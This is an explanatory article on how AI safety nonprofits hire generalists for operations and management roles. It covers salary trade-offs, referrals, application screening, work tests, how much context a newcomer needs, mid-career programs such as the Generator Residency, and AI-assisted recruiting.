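It's harder to tell whether higher pay would solve the problem. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked some leaders whether they would raise salaries to attract more people. One guessed that a 50% rise would increase hiring by about 10%. Total costs would go up by about 30%, because existing staff would probably need a rise too. An organisation that spends $3 million a year and makes ten hires would therefore pay $900,000 in the first year for one extra hire, although existing staff might also work better and stay longer. The median leader in the same survey valued a senior hire at about $330,000 a year. So an organisation can have good reason not to raise pay, even if it has spare money and wants more staff.

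Other leaders worried that higher salaries would cause resentment among existing staff or look bad to donors. Some thought qualified people barely existed. One thought the problem was learning to trust and train people who could eventually do the work. These answers covered every kind of role, and nobody described raising the salary for an operations post and searching again.

The hiring manager who saw no shortage in 2022 suspected that other organisations struggled to hire partly because many operations jobs paid relatively little and required living in an expensive city. 80,000 Hours says that salaries at AI safety organisations have risen. Another obstacle is that experienced managers may have families and demanding jobs, which leave little time for the courses and conferences where people learn about the field.

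Like the career advisers, most of those who announce a shortage benefit from a larger pool of applicants. The Residency's organisers, for example, described the gap while inviting applications. They could still be right, but much of the harm falls on applicants if the claim is exaggerated or out of date. The 2018 article helped attract enough people to make the jobs competitive within about two years. In the 2022 discussion, a mid-career operations worker hoping to join an effective altruism organisation reported feeling "somewhat disappointed" on reading the article with its updated note.

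## How employers choose, and who gets in

A ten-person nonprofit hiring a program manager will probably start with people its staff already know. The two generalists who interviewed employers in 2026 found that most hires came through a personal connection, such as a departing colleague's recommendation or a meeting at a conference. Four interviewees said so outright, and all but one of the others implied it. In 2025, Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, offered $5,000 to anyone who referred the generalist it hired.

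Ben West, who hires generalists, explained the appeal of recruiting through trusted contacts in a reply to Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. In West's view, an advertisement for "highly skilled" people mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, whereas a trusted contact can judge who meets the standard. The drawback, West wrote, is that this method never reaches anyone outside West's own circle.

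Employers can also ask a headhunter such as 80,000 Hours, but De Santis reports that roughly half the people eventually hired for the jobs it helps recruit for were never in its database. Some of them may still have had ties to the field, such as a referral or years of work in AI safety.

### From application to trial

If the nonprofit advertises a job, someone has to read the applications. One organisation received 670 for a single special-projects post. According to interviewees and other accounts, each application takes between 30 seconds and five minutes to read, so reading all 670 would take about 5.5 to 56 hours.

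Application forms often include short questions about AI safety and the organisation's priorities. 80,000 Hours says experienced professionals are often rejected at this stage, or at an early interview, because their answers don't show enough understanding of either. The rejection may be too vague for them to learn the reason. One mid-career grantmaker, commenting on Ross (2026), *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, described applying to Coefficient Giving after seeing an advertisement on LinkedIn. Coefficient Giving rejected the application with detailed feedback, and the applicant attributed the rejection to an "obvious lack of field signal". An acquaintance who worked there had sent the applicant links to career advice, and the applicant later took a BlueDot Impact course.

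AI has made written answers less useful, since anyone can now produce a fluent one in minutes. One recruiter described applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs when they got on a call. Good candidates whom nobody in the field knows probably lose the most, because a thoughtful letter no longer sets them apart.

The next step is a work test, in which applicants do a sample of the job. A would-be program manager might draft a workshop budget or decide which of twenty requests to handle first. This was the only method that employers in the study came close to agreeing on, at least for operations jobs. One organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly when they tried the work, while someone with a less obvious background did well by setting priorities and thinking independently. The test has to match the job, though, and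 one candidate reported being tested on different skills from those in the advertisement.

Interviews then cover motivation, judgement and knowledge of the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about the events candidates had attended, the programs they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. These questions favour people who have spent time in the community. Some experienced candidates had interviewers who knew little about the kind of work they were assessing.

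The last stage may be a trial of several days or longer, which is hard for anyone who works full-time, has young children or needs to arrange a visa. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included eight hours of work tests, several interviews with leaders and a trial.

All this takes a lot of applicants' time. If 500 people apply and only 50 make a serious effort, spending four hours each, those 50 spend 200 hours in total, 196 of them by people who don't get the job. In *Applying to EA orgs* (2025), a recruiter reports applying to 16 effective altruism organisations and spending more than 100 hours on the search, despite having already held four part-time jobs in the movement.

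### How much should a newcomer know?

Employers disagree most about how much context a candidate needs before starting. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025) calls a lack of context the least obvious reason skilled people fail early in a hiring round.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want context and motivation in senior hires. First, they make judgement calls and sometimes stand in for the organisation's leaders. A team that expects AI to threaten human survival within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity, and a manager who doesn't understand why may plan on the wrong assumptions. Second, people work better and enjoy the work more when they believe in the mission. Third, much of the knowledge is unwritten, and busy staff have little time to teach it. One expert would accept a candidate with several years less management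 experience if that person could draw up a budget on the assumption that advanced AI will arrive soon.

Several employers in the 2026 interviews would choose professional experience over knowledge of AI safety. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years and sometimes decades to develop. One interviewee said that a senior hire with no AI safety experience, whose job was to deal with outside institutions, learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The interviewee who had done the most hiring said the best sign in an operations candidate was experience at other nonprofits, which have similar legal duties and funding cycles.

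A commenter who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that newcomers could understand the field within weeks without a great deal of individual mentoring. They may reduce its disagreements to a few bullet points and think they understand them, a mistake the commenter admitted making. In the commenter's view, an employer who hires someone without this understanding has to limit how far that person can rise. An accountant might accept that, but a program manager who hopes to run the organisation one day probably won't. Replying to a similar objection, one of the Generator Residency's organisers said that people can take months to learn enough and often don't succeed.

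Whether a new hire can learn on the job depends largely on how many decisions they have to make alone. They can if they take over an established fellowship with a written plan and an experienced director, but not if they have to choose the topic, speakers and funders in the first month. Interviewees disagreed about research management. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without knowledge of research, and another thought seniority mattered more.

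According to the interviewers, nobody has tested either view systematically. A rough calculation shows what an employer would have to believe to keep waiting for someone with context. Suppose the nonprofit can hire an experienced outsider today or wait 26 weeks for a candidate who knows the field. The outsider works at half speed for the first 12 weeks, which costs six weeks of work. If the outsider fails to learn the job, the nonprofit loses all 12 weeks and then waits the 26, a total of 38. With a probability of failure *p*, the expected loss in weeks is:

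6 × (1 − *p*) + 38 × *p*

This is greater than 26 only if *p* is above 0.625, so on these numbers the nonprofit should wait only if it expects such a hire to fail more than about three times in five. The calculation leaves out the hours a leader spends on training and any damage from bad decisions, which could be large if the program manager handles a sensitive relationship with a government. It also assumes that the wait ends in a good hire. Some experienced applicants told the interviewers about employers that preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

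### Caring about the goal

Employers sometimes mistake a lack of context for a lack of mission alignment. A nurse who has lost sleep over AI risk may not know the names of the main organisations, and someone who has worked in the field for years may have stopped believing in it. In the discussion of Marais's account, a communications worker in an unrelated industry said they knew their employer's product and partners well but didn't think much of the product. This person would probably leave for a better job, and an interview that tests vocabulary would not reveal that.

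The employers in the study disagreed about mission alignment too. Some put it first because they could teach context later but could not make someone care. Others thought anyone who applies for an AI safety job at current salaries has already shown some commitment, and that further screening drives away capable people.

Strict screening probably creates part of the shortage that employers describe. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage, while other organisations left posts open for months. But some applicants fail when they try the work, and an easier interview wouldn't help them. An employer could find out how much its screening matters by giving the work test to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject for lack of context and seeing how many pass.

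### Routes in

80,000 Hours reports that many organisations have often preferred to train junior staff for senior posts because experienced outsiders rarely understand the organisation's thinking. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, has said that great junior operations staff can "eat their boss's job". This route suits people early in their careers, but a 45-year-old finance director would have to accept a large drop in seniority to use it.

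Contract work lets employers and workers find out whether they suit each other. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations don't use it enough, though contracts can be hard to find at first. In late 2025, Kairos advertised a part-time contract at $25 to $45 an hour to help run its research training program. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* describes plans for Mangrove, a website that would offer starter projects and connect contractors with organisations.

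Employers do hire from other sectors. BlueDot Impact's May 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, included Joping Chai, who joined the research organisation Apollo Research after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service. Yordanos Asmare had spent more than a decade in recruiting and operations before leading people operations at FAR.AI. These examples may not be typical, because both people work in personnel, where skills transfer easily, and a panel about getting into the field features people who succeeded.

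Marais, a freelance web designer, had a harder time. After becoming worried about AI in late 2025, Marais took introductory courses, spoke to two career advice services and volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the other's website. Marais's income came from commercial work. By June 2026 Marais had promising leads but no paid contract in AI safety. Six months isn't long for a career change, and web design isn't a typical soft-ops job, but people at a major effective altruism conference had told Marais the field needed these skills.

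In a second round of interviews, the two generalists spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and seven felt they could no longer keep going. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading the first study, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

Mid-career programs try to shorten this process. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a four-day accelerator, and the groups Successif and High Impact Professionals advise career changers. Generalists can also apply for fellowships. MATS (2026) added a ten-week track for founders and field-builders that autumn, with a $5,000 monthly stipend, housing and travel. Gen Stream, a one-week course in London, is for people with less experience, but its organisers warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

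### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation, a shared workspace and program organiser in Berkeley, built the Generator Residency for generalists who lack a way to prove themselves. It ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026 with 27 residents, chosen from about 1,500 applicants. They received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. They were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project proposals, then carry out a project with a budget and a mentor. Some could stay for another three months.

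Several residents did ordinary soft-ops jobs. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, writing job descriptions and approaching candidates. Eliana Du did the same kind of work for the head of a team at Constellation, from answering emails to helping to search for a chief executive. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and created a workshop series on managing people, based on the difficulties they described. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field.

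These projects give an employer better evidence than an application form, because a mentor can say how the resident handled real work. But the residency excludes people who can't spend a summer in Berkeley. Gen Stream's organisers, who see their own course as a complement to the residency, say the residency is for people who already have experience.

The organisers hoped that most residents looking for jobs would have full-time ones within a year, by August 2027. Kairos (2026) calls the first cohort successful but gives no placement figures. Across all its programs, it identified around 80 people who later took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations. That total includes researchers, and some of the 80 would presumably have found such jobs anyway.

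### What AI is changing

At 80,000 Hours, an AI system now does part of the recruiter's job by drawing up the first list of candidates. De Santis advertised for headhunters who would typically handle five or more searches a week. Applicants needed good judgement, professional contacts and comfort with AI tools, but no recruiting experience. A separate post was for someone to test and improve the search system. De Santis calls the breadth and quality of the candidate data the team's biggest constraint. The job of improving that data pays £112,000 to £130,000 in London, compared with £84,000 to £109,000 for a headhunter.

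Applications to Kairos rose so quickly that it has had to automate large parts of its operations and screening. It still grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year, and aimed to reach 18 by year-end. Six of the ten posts it advertised were for team heads or program managers, and the other four were more junior. The emphasis on managers is probably due more to the new teams Kairos was creating than to AI. Kairos had also just received $50 million from Coefficient Giving, and an organisation with less money might use the same tools to avoid hiring junior staff at all.

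Neither employer forecasts how many junior staff it will need in a few years. The Residency's organisers think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. If it does, researchers may move into management, as the two interviewers suggested, and compete with generalists for jobs such as research manager.

### Checking your own fit

Someone without a research background can test how much context they have on AI safety by choosing an organisation, reading what it has published and writing a page on how it should spend an extra $500,000 if advanced AI might arrive within three years. They could then ask someone in the field what the page gets wrong. How much context they need varies by employer. 80,000 Hours contrasts MIRI, whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with the policy research centre CSET, which has less of a shared position.

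According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest candidates may have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. People without that experience can ask whether they have ever taken over a messy area of work without clear instructions and left it running better. It also helps to enjoy building systems, such as a staff handbook that works as well for a thousand questions as for ten.

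Advice differs on how to show these abilities to employers. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online. West, replying to Marais, thought applicants should instead show that they have done well at the kind of work they want, which usually doesn't involve writing. So someone applying to manage events might do better to run a small AI safety workshop than to start a blog.

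80,000 Hours encourages experienced people to apply before they feel like experts, because work tests and interviews teach them about the job. Applicants may want to decide beforehand how many months of unpaid effort they can afford, and whether they would take a narrower role that requires less context.
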